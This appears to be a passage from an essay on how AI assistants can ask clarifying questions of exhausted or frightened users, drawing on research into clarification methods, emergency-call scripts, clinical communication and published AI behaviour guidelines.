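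INTENT-SIM estimates how divided the possible readings of a request are. A language model writes a clarifying question about the request, then plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, for example, 80 percent of the simulated answers might be about awards she won and 20 percent about nominations. INTENT-SIM then calculates the *entropy* of these shares, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero if all the answers agree, 0.72 bits for an 80–20 split, and 1 bit for an even split between two readings.

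Zhang and Choi tested how well this score identified the requests where clarification would improve the response. Its accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it beat the other methods in four of six combinations of task and model. The models were GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2, so current ones may do considerably better. Even with this weak signal, clarifying 30 percent of the requests produced, in the best result, 49 percent of the improvement from clarifying all of them.

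Other researchers train assistants to seek *information gain*, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. The model earned a reward when a simulated customer's answer made the customer's true goal seem more likely, and no reward if it didn't ask. Averaged over five agents, the share of tasks completed rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with 1.2 questions per task. In a separate test that varied the maximum number of questions, success rose from about 15 percent with none to over 21 percent with a moderate number, then levelled off or fell. The researchers suggest that too many questions distract the agent, which would be a drawback even if the customer never tired of answering.

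Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for choosing a good question and for asking at the right time. They score a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the correct answer. To teach the model when to ask, they reward it for asking about an ambiguous request, and penalize it equally for failing to ask about one and for asking about a clear one. On questions about financial tables, their larger model asked for clarification on 87 percent of the ambiguous ones and 26 percent of the clear ones. But equal penalties give an unnecessary question the same weight as a missed one, whatever is at stake and whoever has to answer. A designer who wanted the model to treat exhausted users differently would have to change the penalties.

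Information gain also doesn't account for stakes. If an assistant is evenly split between two greetings for the sick-day email, or between two strengths of syrup, the entropy and the information gained from an answer are the same. The value of information is higher for the syrup because a wrong strength could do more harm than a wrong greeting.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared a value-of-information assistant, REVOIR, with two alternatives on ambiguous factual questions. One alternative used information gain, and the other asked until its uncertainty had fallen far enough. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, all three answered about equally well, but the alternatives asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. That difference matters a good deal to someone who finds each answer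 an effort.

REVOIR also accounts for what the assistant would learn if it guessed and the user corrected it, so d and r matter here. The method was tested in conversations where the assistant's first answer was final and in others where the user could correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification overall, counting both questions and corrections, when corrections were possible. However, the "user" was another language model, instructed to correct any answer that did not address its intent. That makes d close to 1, the most favourable setting for guessing. The researchers also tried an "inattentive" simulated user, and they call tests with real users an important next step.

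Real people's corrections can be much less helpful than a simulated user's. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play an operator who knew facts that were missing from a planning agent's records. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of replies from a standard simulated user. Participants were told to answer only questions about specific objects, which may have made them less forthcoming. Still, the share of unworkable plans fell from 32.9 to 7.6 percent after up to two revisions. Nothing suggests these participants were tired or upset. If exhausted users leave out at least as much, r will often amount to several messages.

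Estimates of c are cruder still. Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty for every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In one experiment, the assistant asked questions to identify either an animal or a disease, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. When the penalty was low, the value-of-information method did better than every rival, including those tuned for each penalty. At the two highest penalties it did worse than the best rival, and at the highest it would have done better never to ask. Across all their experiments it matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, but for an exhausted user, the penalty for each question is high. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, so p may be least reliable where L is large.

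### Training on patient and impatient users

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, published in October 2026, describes an attempt to train an assistant for users who may stop answering. The researchers started with 479 very detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. It could question a simulated user who had the full description but was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description of the image and was rewarded according to the share of hidden details it recovered. Nobody told it which questions were good, so it had to learn that from the results.

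The researchers trained one version of the assistant with a patient simulated user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient one, who stopped answering at an unpredictable point. If the assistant asked as many questions as it could, the impatient user would answer about two thirds of them on average.

In tests with a patient simulated user and one question per hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7 percent of the details. The version trained with patient users recovered 78.2 percent, and the version trained with impatient users recovered 76.4 percent. When they couldn't ask anything, all three recovered between 13.6 and 18.2 percent, so training mainly improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

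Training with an impatient user gave no clear advantage, even with impatient users. The version trained this way recovered 65.9 percent of the details from them, compared with 69.1 percent for the version trained with a patient user. If the impatient-trained version learned to ask its most valuable questions first, that did not help it recover more. When they could choose when to stop, both versions tended to stop too early and recovered less as a result.

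For the preregistered study with people, the researchers therefore tested only the patient-trained version against the untrained one. They analysed 456 rounds by 76 participants, who each completed three rounds with each assistant. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a prompt meant to reproduce it. They then answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15, before seeing the resulting image.

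People answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds compared with 534. The similarity between the generated image and the photograph rose by 0.0160 after the trained assistant's questions and by 0.0085 after the untrained one's, on a scale where identical images score 1. These changes are small, and the researchers didn't ask whether participants preferred the results. The trained assistant's advantage was clearest among people who answered three to five questions, and wasn't significant among those who answered none or one.

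After statistical adjustment, the trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. A round averaged 267 words of dialogue, compared with 195 for the untrained assistant. Whether this lowers or raises c depends on the user. Someone with little time may prefer three long questions to five short ones, but a person who can barely hold a sentence in mind may not. The researchers caution that their measures do not show a reduction in mental effort.

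The image study is relevant to the worker and the parent mostly because it found that practice with simulated users can make a model's questions more useful to real people. The study provides less evidence about when to ask. In the sessions with people, the assistant asked a question at every turn until the participant ended the conversation, so it never had to choose between asking and guessing. An exhausted user of such an assistant would have to decide when the questions should stop.

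The answers were also unusually easy to give. Participants could look at the photograph at any time, as a parent can look at a label, so they didn't have to rely on memory or form a preference on the spot, which kept e low. The only harm from an error was a less accurate picture. The reward counted every hidden detail equally, whereas a wrong syrup strength matters far more than a wrong greeting. Participants had no chance to correct the image, so the experiment provides no evidence on d. The researchers also did not recruit people in distress. Those who stopped after two questions may have been bored, satisfied or eager to finish, and the researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough.

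### What the formula leaves out

The worked example has one gap and one question, but real requests often have several gaps, and the value of one answer can depend on the others. Tang and colleagues measure this with *regret*, the loss that even the safest plan risks when the planner doesn't know a fact, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a task about driving passengers, one vehicle had to return early. The regret from not knowing this was 0.353 if the planner knew none of the other missing facts, but only 0.007 if it knew them all. For a limit on how long each ride could last, regret instead rose from 0 to 0.141 once the planner knew the other facts. An assistant that scores each question separately could therefore ask about the wrong thing or stop too soon. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as a limitation that REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

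The formula also leaves out any effect a question has on the user beyond the effort of answering. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the recommendation that followed. If tired users do the same, asking about one gap may lower d for each of the assistant's remaining guesses.

Some users won't answer. A parent who gives up at the second question gets no help and may guess the dose. The formula could also count this against asking, as the chance that the user gives up multiplied by the harm that follows. That chance probably rises with exhaustion. Waiting for an answer can also do harm when the user needs help quickly.

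A question can also intrude on the user's privacy. Dong and colleagues point out that an assistant trying to reduce its uncertainty may ask for sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, and argue that users should be able to decline. A worker who hasn't said why they are off sick may have left the reason out on purpose.

Finally, the formula compares averages, so a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 10. That seems reasonable for emails but less so for a child's safety, where many people would accept a lot of inconvenience to avoid a small chance of disaster. With the regret measure, an assistant doesn't need probabilities, because it chooses the plan whose worst case is least bad. But if it applied that rule to every possible danger, it would have to treat every message from a tired user as a potential emergency.

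## How the wording, number and order of questions change their burden

*The CPR LifeLinks Implementation Toolkit*, a guide from a US government programme, advises emergency call-takers to assume that every call concerns a cardiac arrest (a heart that has stopped pumping blood) until something rules it out, although only 1 to 2 percent of calls involve one. This is practical because two short questions are usually enough to find out, and most frightened callers can answer them.

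The burden of answering, *c* in the worked example, therefore depends on what the assistant asks, the words it uses and the order of its questions, as well as on how tired or frightened the user is.

### Two questions in an emergency

A patient in cardiac arrest needs someone to press hard and fast on their chest (CPR) until help arrives, and their chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 percent for each minute without it. The emergency call-taker gets the address and phone number, then asks whether the patient is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. If both answers are no, the call-taker starts giving instructions. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* set a target of under 90 seconds for recognising the arrest and under 150 seconds for the first compression.

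Some scripts begin with an open question. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* describes one from an English ambulance service, in which the call-taker first asks the caller to say exactly what happened. The answer can make a closed question unnecessary. For example, the toolkit advises call-takers not to ask whether a man is conscious if his wife has already said she found him on the ground and can't wake him.

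If the caller can't tell whether the patient is breathing normally, the toolkit advises starting CPR anyway. *Implementation of a dispatch-instruction protocol for cardiopulmonary resuscitation* describes a protocol from Nara, Japan, in which dispatchers likewise count it as a sign of cardiac arrest if the caller can't describe the patient's breathing. The dispatchers are guessing, but starting CPR by mistake does less harm than withholding it by mistake. According to the American Heart Association, about 1 in 50 adults who receive chest compressions by mistake are injured, and those injuries were all to the chest wall.

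Even a short question should be asked only if its answer justifies the delay. In *Increasing bystander CPR*, Orpet, Riesenberg and colleagues (2015) estimated what would happen if call-takers asked only about consciousness and not about breathing. They reviewed 679 calls about unconscious patients in a large county in Washington State. Of these patients, 135 were in cardiac arrest. Using both questions, call-takers recognised 121 of the arrests, but they also wrongly identified an arrest in 164 of the other 544 patients. The breathing question took a median of 14 seconds. Without it, call-takers could have caught the 14 arrests they missed, but would have offered CPR instructions for 380 more people who did not need them.

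Orpet and colleagues concluded that dropping the question might not be worth it, partly because even rare injuries would add up if many countries dropped it.

Whether to drop the question is a close call. About half of the patients whom call-takers wrongly thought were in cardiac arrest received compressions, so dropping the question might mean nearly 200 more people receive them needlessly. At an injury rate of 1 in 50, about four of them would be injured, which has to be weighed against the 14 people whose hearts had stopped.

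Closed questions also fail when the caller understands the words differently from the dispatcher. Callers don't always know what "conscious" means, so the toolkit suggests "awake" instead. Breathing is harder to ask about, because people in cardiac arrest often gasp, and a relative may take the gasps for breathing. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* quotes a caller who said that the patient was breathing but not reacting. When the dispatcher asked whether the chest was moving properly, the caller replied "I would think so", and the dispatcher abandoned the cardiac arrest protocol. The caller was unsure, but the question made it easy to say yes. The toolkit suggests having the caller hold the phone to the patient's mouth so that the call-taker can listen.

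The order of questions also matters. The review *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* describes a study in which call-takers took longer to recognise cardiac arrest if they pursued the caller's main complaint before asking whether the patient was conscious and breathing. A review that the Red Cross summarises found no strategy with better results than asking those two questions, but it also found no randomised trials comparing the alternatives.

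Distress seems to interfere less than expected with emergency calls about cardiac arrest. In *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* (2023), Tuffley, Folke and colleagues had trained listeners rate 655 Danish emergency calls. The listeners judged 211 callers emotionally stressed, of whom 62 percent were crying and 49 percent were not paying attention. Dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest after a median of 73 seconds with stressed callers and 74 seconds with the others. Compressions began in 76.8 percent of the stressed callers' cases and 73.9 percent of the rest. They began 18 seconds later with stressed callers, but that difference could be due to chance.

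The study included only arrests that the dispatcher recognised, so it leaves out any calls where distress prevented recognition. Stressed callers also reported more obstacles, most often that they couldn't move the patient. But in *Performance review of regional emergency medical service pre‐arrival cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, the caller's distress prevented instructions in only 15 of 481 recognised cases. Many severely distressed people can evidently still answer a short question about something in front of them.

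### "Do you want to?" and "we're going to"

Once the call-taker suspects a cardiac arrest, the caller still has to agree to do CPR. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025) cites refusal rates from 23.5 to 50.3 percent.

Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018), in *‘We're going to do CPR’*, examined how dispatchers introduced CPR in 424 calls. When dispatchers asked whether callers were willing ("do you want to do CPR?"), 43 percent agreed. When dispatchers said CPR was necessary ("we need to do CPR"), 84 percent agreed, and when they said it was about to happen ("we are going to do CPR"), 97 percent did. Of the 66 callers who declined at first, 25 agreed after dispatchers tried again.

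The dispatchers chose their own words, and they may have been more likely to ask "do you want to?" when they heard reluctance, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the gap is very large, and the wording could plausibly contribute to it. "Do you want to?" makes a terrified person decide whether to start CPR when they may think they are incapable of it or that the patient is already dead. "We're going to" doesn't require that decision, though the caller can still object.

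An assistant can borrow this for harmless steps. "I'll write this for today only" is easier on the exhausted worker than "Would you like me to write this for today only?", and leaves just as much room to say no. But the percentages measure agreement, and people may agree just as readily to a bad instruction. Dispatchers can accept that risk because unnecessary compressions rarely do much harm. They also know when to stop. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, a call-taker recalls accepting a refusal from a man who wanted a very old and ill woman to die peacefully. (How far patients want others to decide for them varies a good deal.)

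### "Something else" and "anything else"

A single word can change what people disclose. In *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care* (2007), Heritage, Robinson and colleagues tested two ways of asking patients whether they had further concerns. Before seeing one of 20 family doctors, 224 patients with acute problems listed their concerns on a form. The doctors each saw a few patients as usual and were then randomly assigned one of two questions. After a patient described the main problem, the doctor asked either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else".

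Asking about "something else" eliminated 78 percent of the concerns patients had listed that would otherwise have gone unaddressed. Results with "anything else" were not statistically distinguishable from those with no added question. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, about 90 percent said yes to "something" and 53 percent to "anything". The usual explanation is that "any" is associated with negative statements, such as "I don't have any", and so encourages people to answer no. Visits did not become longer, and patients did not raise more unlisted concerns, so "something" apparently didn't push them to invent problems.

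The patients had just written their concerns down, which probably made them easier to mention. A frightened user may have made no such list. But the change adds no work for the user, and the wording is easy to get wrong. *Clinician–patient communication* (Rodin, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2009), a Canadian guideline for cancer care, recommends asking whether there is "anything more" the patient would like to discuss. This was not meant as exact wording, but a doctor who followed it literally would be using the weaker form.

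Some clinics give patients a list of suggested questions, which spares them from having to think of their own, though distressed patients may struggle with the list. Chawak, Chittem and colleagues (2020), in *The Question‐prompt list (QPL)*, review trials in which cancer patients with a list often asked more questions, especially about their prognosis. The effects on anxiety and consultation length were mixed. In one trial, patients given a list without their oncologist's encouragement to use it were more anxious afterwards than patients with no list. Patients whose oncologist did encourage it were less anxious than those given the list alone, and their consultations were shorter. In a palliative care trial, the list lengthened consultations from 30.5 to 37.5 minutes. An assistant that offers a menu of topics should therefore be ready to deal with whichever one the user picks.

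### Checking what someone has understood

Clinicians also learn *ask-tell-ask*, in which they ask what the patient already knows, give the information, then ask what the patient has understood or still wants to know. Rodin and colleagues recommend both questions, and their example of the first is "Tell me, in your own words, what you understand about your condition?" From the answer, the clinician learns what to leave out and which mistaken beliefs to correct.

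That opening question is also hard to answer for someone who can barely put a sentence together. The evidence for the sequence is weaker than its popularity suggests. The guideline cites recordings of consultations, summary letters and the presence of a companion as ways to improve understanding and recall, but these are memory aids, and their success does not show that asking first helps. An assistant can often get the benefit without asking, because the wording of a request already shows something about what the user knows.

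*Teach-back* has more direct support. The clinician asks the patient to explain the instructions in their own words, or to show how they will carry them out, then corrects any mistakes. In *Closing the Loop* (2003), Schillinger and colleagues recorded visits by 74 patients who had diabetes and low health literacy. Doctors checked only 12 percent of the new concepts they introduced to see whether patients had understood them. Patients whose doctors checked had better blood sugar control, but the estimate was very imprecise, and doctors who check may be better in other ways.

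Griffey and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial of teach-back among emergency patients with limited health literacy. Patients who received it understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up instructions better than those who received the standard instructions, but they did not feel that they had understood more and were no more satisfied. "Does that make sense?" is therefore a poor substitute for teach-back, because patients answer it from their own impression of their understanding, which did not improve in the trial even though their understanding did.

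Clinicians are also taught to give information in small pieces and check each one before going on. With a chatbot, this can help people remember more but also make the work harder. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot and six deliberately inconvenient ones. One of these gave only one sentence per reply. Afterwards, participants almost always recognised a sentence they had written with it, compared with 63 percent of the time for the ordinary chatbot. But they sent an average of 6.0 messages instead of 2.1, took longer and found the work more demanding. Participants were remembering their own writing, so the gain in memory may not carry over to medical instructions, though the extra messages almost certainly would.

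For an exhausted user, it is best to give short steps, in order, in a single reply. If a mistake would be serious, such as when a parent is about to give medicine, the assistant should end with one check by asking the user to explain the steps back. This is unnecessary for a task like a sick-day email.

### Responding to emotion first

Clinicians often respond to a patient's emotion before they ask for facts or give any. They reason that fear occupies a patient's attention, so the patient will take in little until it subsides. This fits the film experiment, in which frightened readers understood less of a consent form. A patient who feels heard may also say more.

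Two video experiments tested part of this reasoning. In *The Power of Clinicians' Affective Communication* (2014), Sep, van Osch and colleagues randomly assigned 50 healthy women to watch one of two versions of a consultation in which a doctor tells a patient that her cancer is incurable. In one version, the doctor also assured the patient of continuing support. Viewers of that version calmed down more, as measured by skin conductance, and remembered more of what the doctor said. In *Can 40 Seconds of Compassion Reduce Patient Anxiety?* (1999), Fogarty and colleagues showed 210 women a video with or without a short compassionate passage. The passage reduced anxiety, but recall was low in both groups.

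Both experiments compared including the supportive remarks with leaving them out, and the viewers were not hearing about their own illness. The results support saying something kind, but they don't show that it has to come before the facts, because neither experiment varied the order.

Emergency call-takers, by contrast, generally ask their two questions straight away and put the comfort into the instructions, with phrases such as "we can do this together". In the Danish calls, dispatchers encouraged 62 percent of stressed callers throughout the call, compared with 54 percent of the others. Call-takers interviewed for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* said that starting CPR gave callers an action to focus on instead of their panic. Asking the parent at 4 a.m. to fetch the bottle may calm them more than a paragraph about how stressful fevers are.

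When a user mainly wants support, an assistant can learn some of what it would otherwise ask from how they respond to its replies. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps several guesses about what a user needs, such as comfort or practical advice. It predicts how the user would respond to each possible reply if each guess were right. It favours replies that draw on what has worked before and for which these predictions differ, because the user's next message will then show which guess is right. The method outperformed the methods it was compared with on three benchmarks, but the tests used simulated users, who do not get more upset when a reply doesn't suit their needs.

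### Open questions, choices and too many questions

Choosing from a list usually takes less effort than composing an answer, but the list affects what people say. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was one of five options read aloud, 58 percent chose it, but only 35 percent named it when the question was open. In the open version, 43 percent gave an answer outside those five, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the list. Adding "or something else" to a list is therefore unlikely to recover everything it leaves out.

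A question that lists possible answers may lead users to leave out anything not listed. This matters little when an assistant asks whether a worker wants a formal or a friendly email to a boss, since those options cover most of what the worker might send. It matters more with symptoms, because a parent who sees "cough, rash or vomiting?" may not mention that the child has a stiff neck.

Lists also help by keeping the options on the screen, so that the user doesn't have to remember them. According to *The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026), people become overloaded when the number of items they need, minus the number they can see, exceeds the roughly four that they can hold in mind. If a user needs eight items, seeing only one puts them three over the limit, while seeing four keeps them within it. Reddy was writing about data analysis and did not test this formula on users, but applying it takes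 little effort. When a question depends on the user's earlier answers, the assistant should repeat those answers.

Researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index to compare how demanding interfaces feel. People rate mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. Chen and Gero used five of its six scales. One of their inconvenient chatbots replied only with questions that challenged the user's thinking. It raised the workload ratings and nearly doubled the average time, from 3.15 to 6.11 minutes, which was longer than people took to write without a chatbot. Some participants liked it, and on average they remembered more of their own text. One participant who already knew what to argue and wanted only supporting information found the questions frustrating.

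The experiment probably overstates the burden of an ordinary clarifying question, because its questions were meant to make people think rather than to get information from them. It also shows only how demanding the exchange felt, and a tired person may find a question easy but still answer it wrongly.

The quality of a question can matter more than the number. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues gave people search tasks with clarifying questions of high, middling or low quality. Good questions improved the results and people's satisfaction. Middling and poor ones did harm, and people might have been better off with no questions. An assistant that can't think of a good question should probably guess and tell the user it is guessing.

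A long series of questions also encourages *satisficing*, survey researchers' term for giving the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Krosnick (1991) argued that people are more likely to do this when a question is difficult, when they are less able to answer it and when they are less motivated. Exhaustion plausibly reduces both ability and motivation, and bad wording makes a question more difficult. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) varied the order of questions in a web survey whose stated length ranged from 10 to 30 minutes. The later a question came, the faster, shorter and more uniform the answers were.

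Making people write more does not necessarily get more information from them. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots refused any message under 20 words, and one participant got round the limit by typing strings of repeated letters.

Each additional question can raise both the total burden of answering and *e*, the chance of a misleading answer in the worked example. Three questions in a chat are much less to answer than a half-hour survey, and rested users will barely notice them. With an exhausted user, it is safer to assume that the first answer will be the most careful, and to ask first about whatever would do the most harm if wrong.

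### The fever question, badly and well put

Suppose the assistant replies to the parent at 4 a.m.: "To provide accurate guidance, please tell me your child's age, weight and temperature, how long the fever has lasted, any other symptoms, allergies or medical conditions, the medication and concentration you have, and whether any doses were recently administered." Each question sounds responsible, but the parent has to find or remember ten answers and type them while looking after a sick child.

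A better reply would be: "I'll help you work this out. If your child is under three months old, hard to wake or struggling to breathe, get medical help now. Otherwise, what is the medicine called, and what are the numbers before 'mg' and 'ml' on the bottle? You can send a photo instead." Once the parent answers, the assistant would ask for the child's weight, and then, "What medicines has your child had since yesterday evening?"

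The better version leaves out the temperature and how long the fever has lasted, which may help to decide whether the child needs a doctor but don't change the dose. Allergies and medical conditions can make the medicine unsuitable. Instead of asking about them, the assistant can say that the dose is for a child with no allergy to the medicine and no condition that makes it unsafe.

The danger signs appear as a statement, so a parent whose child has none of them doesn't have to type a reply. But a parent can skim past a warning more easily than a question, which makes this weaker than the call-taker's approach. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the danger is, and some dangers, such as suicide, call for a direct question.

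Stress makes it harder to keep several questions in mind, so asking them one at a time reduces the burden, though it takes two more messages. A calm parent might prefer all three questions at once, and the pharmacist who typed "14 kg" certainly would.

The parent can answer the question about the bottle by reading the label rather than from memory. The question describes what to look for without suggesting an answer. A choice between two common strengths would be quicker, but a parent might settle for the first one that seems plausible, and the wrong strength could double or halve the dose. Sending a photo avoids typing, but the assistant may then have to read a blurred label. The question about the bottle comes first partly because the bottle usually has a dosing table on it, so a parent who gives up on the conversation at that point still has the table.

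"What medicines has your child already had?" assumes there may have been some, much as "something else" does, but a parent who has given none can still say so in a word. "Any doses recently administered?" makes "no" the easy answer, and "recently" could mean an hour or a day. The "something else" wording worked in a doctor's office, and expecting the same effect in a typed chat is an extrapolation.

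After telling a parent the dose, the assistant can add a small teach-back question: "When you've drawn it up, what number does the syringe show?" If it asked how much the parent was going to give, the parent could copy the number from the screen. Looking at the syringe gives them a chance to notice if it holds the wrong amount.

### What a clinician has that an assistant lacks

Much of this advice comes from people who could see or hear the person they were questioning. A call-taker can listen for gasping, and a doctor can see that a patient has stopped following. An assistant that receives only text cannot tell whether "ok" means that a parent has understood or has given up. It sometimes has to ask about things a clinician could see at a glance, which adds to the burden on the user.

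Clinicians can also correct a mistake later. If a call-taker wrongly assumes a cardiac arrest, the ambulance crew will discover the error when they arrive. Rodin and colleagues advise doctors who give bad news to arrange another appointment, for example within 24 hours to two weeks. A user may never return to the chat, so the assistant should ask about anything dangerous before it answers, even if a doctor could reasonably leave the same question until the next visit.

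Emergency call-takers also work under oversight that an assistant may lack. The American Heart Association's standards require a medical director for each call centre and a review of every call in which crews attempt resuscitation, so someone other than the caller is supposed to notice and correct a faulty script. The parent with the syringe may be the only person who sees the assistant's answer. If an assistant talked about a dose in the tone a call-taker uses to say "we're going to do CPR", it would invite the same trust without that oversight or an ambulance on the way.

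## Answering first on a stated assumption

Even a well-worded question doesn't help the user until they answer it. An assistant can often help straight away and deal with the missing information in the same reply. It can do this in several ways, which make different demands on a tired user.

### Four replies to the sick-day email

The exhausted worker's request left out the tone, the reason and the length of the absence. An assistant that answers on a stated assumption drafts an email that begins "I won't be in today" and says it guessed that the absence is for one day. The worker only has to read the draft if the guess is right, and replying "whole week" is enough to correct it if not.

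In a *branched answer*, the assistant covers more than one possibility and says when each applies. It could write one email with two endings: "See you tomorrow" if the worker expects to be back, and "I'll let you know tonight how I'm doing" if they aren't sure. The worker doesn't have to reply to the assistant, but still has to choose an ending and delete the other.

The assistant can also draft the email for today's absence and add one question, "Is it just today?" The worker can ignore the question and still have an email to send, unlike if the assistant had asked first. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published standing instructions for its assistant Claude, says Claude should try not to overwhelm people with more than one question per response. The question here should be about the length of the absence, because the boss will plan around it and the worker can judge the tone from the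 draft.

The question should also be one the worker can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on software tasks, argues that a question has little practical value if the user can't supply the information, even when that information is important. The worker may not know yet how to answer "When will you be back?", but can answer "Is it just today?" with "not sure." The paper treats generic questions such as "Can you provide more details?" as easy to answer. That may be true for programmers, but an exhausted user would have to work out which details the assistant wants.

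Finally, the assistant can take a safe, reversible step while it asks. If it has access to the worker's email, it can save a draft to the boss and ask how long the absence will be before sending it. This is only safe if the user can stop replying at that point without harm. If the worker falls asleep before answering, the boss hears nothing. It may be better to write an email that suits an absence of either a day or a week, such as "I won't be in today. I'll let you know about tomorrow." The question about length can then wait.

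Stating a guess can also help users notice what they left out. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes SIDECAR, a tool that shows people the decisions an AI agent has made on their behalf. One participant said it revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about." Another found its suggestions for a restaurant video off-target, but they gave the participant the idea of ending with a shot of the restaurant's logo. Similarly, a worker who reads "today" in the draft may realise they won't be well enough tomorrow either.

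An assistant's unstated guesses can often be right and still be unreliable. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports a test that covered 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and left some of them out of the instructions. Models often met the missing requirements anyway, but inconsistently, and their performance on these was more likely to get worse after a model update. A user who relies on an assistant's guesses may get no warning of such a change unless the assistant states what it assumed.

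### OpenAI's clause on when to ask

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows all of these replies. The version of 27 October 2025 lets the assistant ask a question, state or confirm its assumptions, make an informed guess, take a safe and conservative action, say what information would improve the answer, or combine these. OpenAI has since revised the document twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* don't list a change to this guidance, but both revisions included small unspecified edits, so the current wording may differ.

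Under the clause, the assistant should first try to fill the gap from the context or from trusted sources, such as the user's files or the web. If it is still uncertain, it should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience and delay of asking. By default it should attempt the task and tell the user what information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult to attempt with what it has. Where possible, it should ask and begin preliminary work at the same time.

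This is close to the comparison in the worked example, but it leaves out the chance that the user notices an error. OpenAI's advice to state an assumption instead of asking a trivial question doesn't cover users who can't correct the assumption or are too tired to try. That advice is a "guideline", which means the context of a conversation can implicitly override it. An assistant could therefore treat "cant think" as a reason to ask less or as a sign that the user will miss a wrong guess, and the cost test doesn't settle which matters more.

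The clause describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from what they do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour.

### The four examples with an exhausted user

OpenAI illustrates the clause with short example replies, including one to a user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester, rather than first asking whether they meant New York or Minnesota. This advice hardly changes for an exhausted user. Someone who wants Minnesota may not read as far as the invitation, but "New York" appears in the first line and they can correct it with one word.

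Experience with a commercial assistant also supports answering first. *ECLAIR* (2025), which describes a system that asks clarifying questions about Adobe's software, reports that some users type only keywords, as they would in a search engine, and that inferring what they mean often serves them better than asking. In one example, the reply ends with a list of other products the user might have meant. This was an observation, not a controlled comparison, and people who type keywords may not be exhausted.

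In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. OpenAI says the assistant should ask which team, unless it remembers that the user follows San Francisco, and counts a guess without any context as a violation. Guessing is more defensible than that when the user is exhausted, because they have to reply to every question but only to a guess that is wrong. A fan recognises the wrong team at once, and correcting it takes no more effort than answering a question. However, the user may have to scroll past dozens of names to find out that the guess was wrong, and a guess among three teams could easily be wrong more often than right.

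When someone asks for help with a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask whether the card should be romantic, funny or both, and whether there are any special memories or qualities to mention. OpenAI counts a generic card as a violation because it "would not really advance the conversation". But to answer the question about memories, an exhausted user has to recall something and put it into words, which are two of the things they may find hardest. The assistant can't guess a memory, so a draft with one question is a good compromise. It could write two warm sentences with a gap between them, then ask, "What's one thing he did lately that you were glad of?" If the user doesn't answer, they can close the gap and still have a card.

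Distress could also make it more important to ask about tone. If the user has mentioned that the husband is seriously ill, a joke that would suit most couples might hurt, so the assistant should ask before including one.

In the last example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. OpenAI counts both a flat refusal and the guess that it "looks like ibuprofen" as violations. Guessing is no more acceptable when the user is exhausted. Stating the assumption would give little protection, because the user is asking because they don't know what the pill is. The assistant can make its question easier to answer by offering to look at a second photo. It should then repeat the medicine's full name in its answer so that the user can compare it with the bottle, in case either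 of them misread the label.

### Direct answers and answers after questions

Some gaps call for a question, as the pill bottle example shows, but the experiment by Zheng and colleagues makes it harder to defend asking as the careful choice everywhere. It tested what people do with an answer after the assistant has questioned them.

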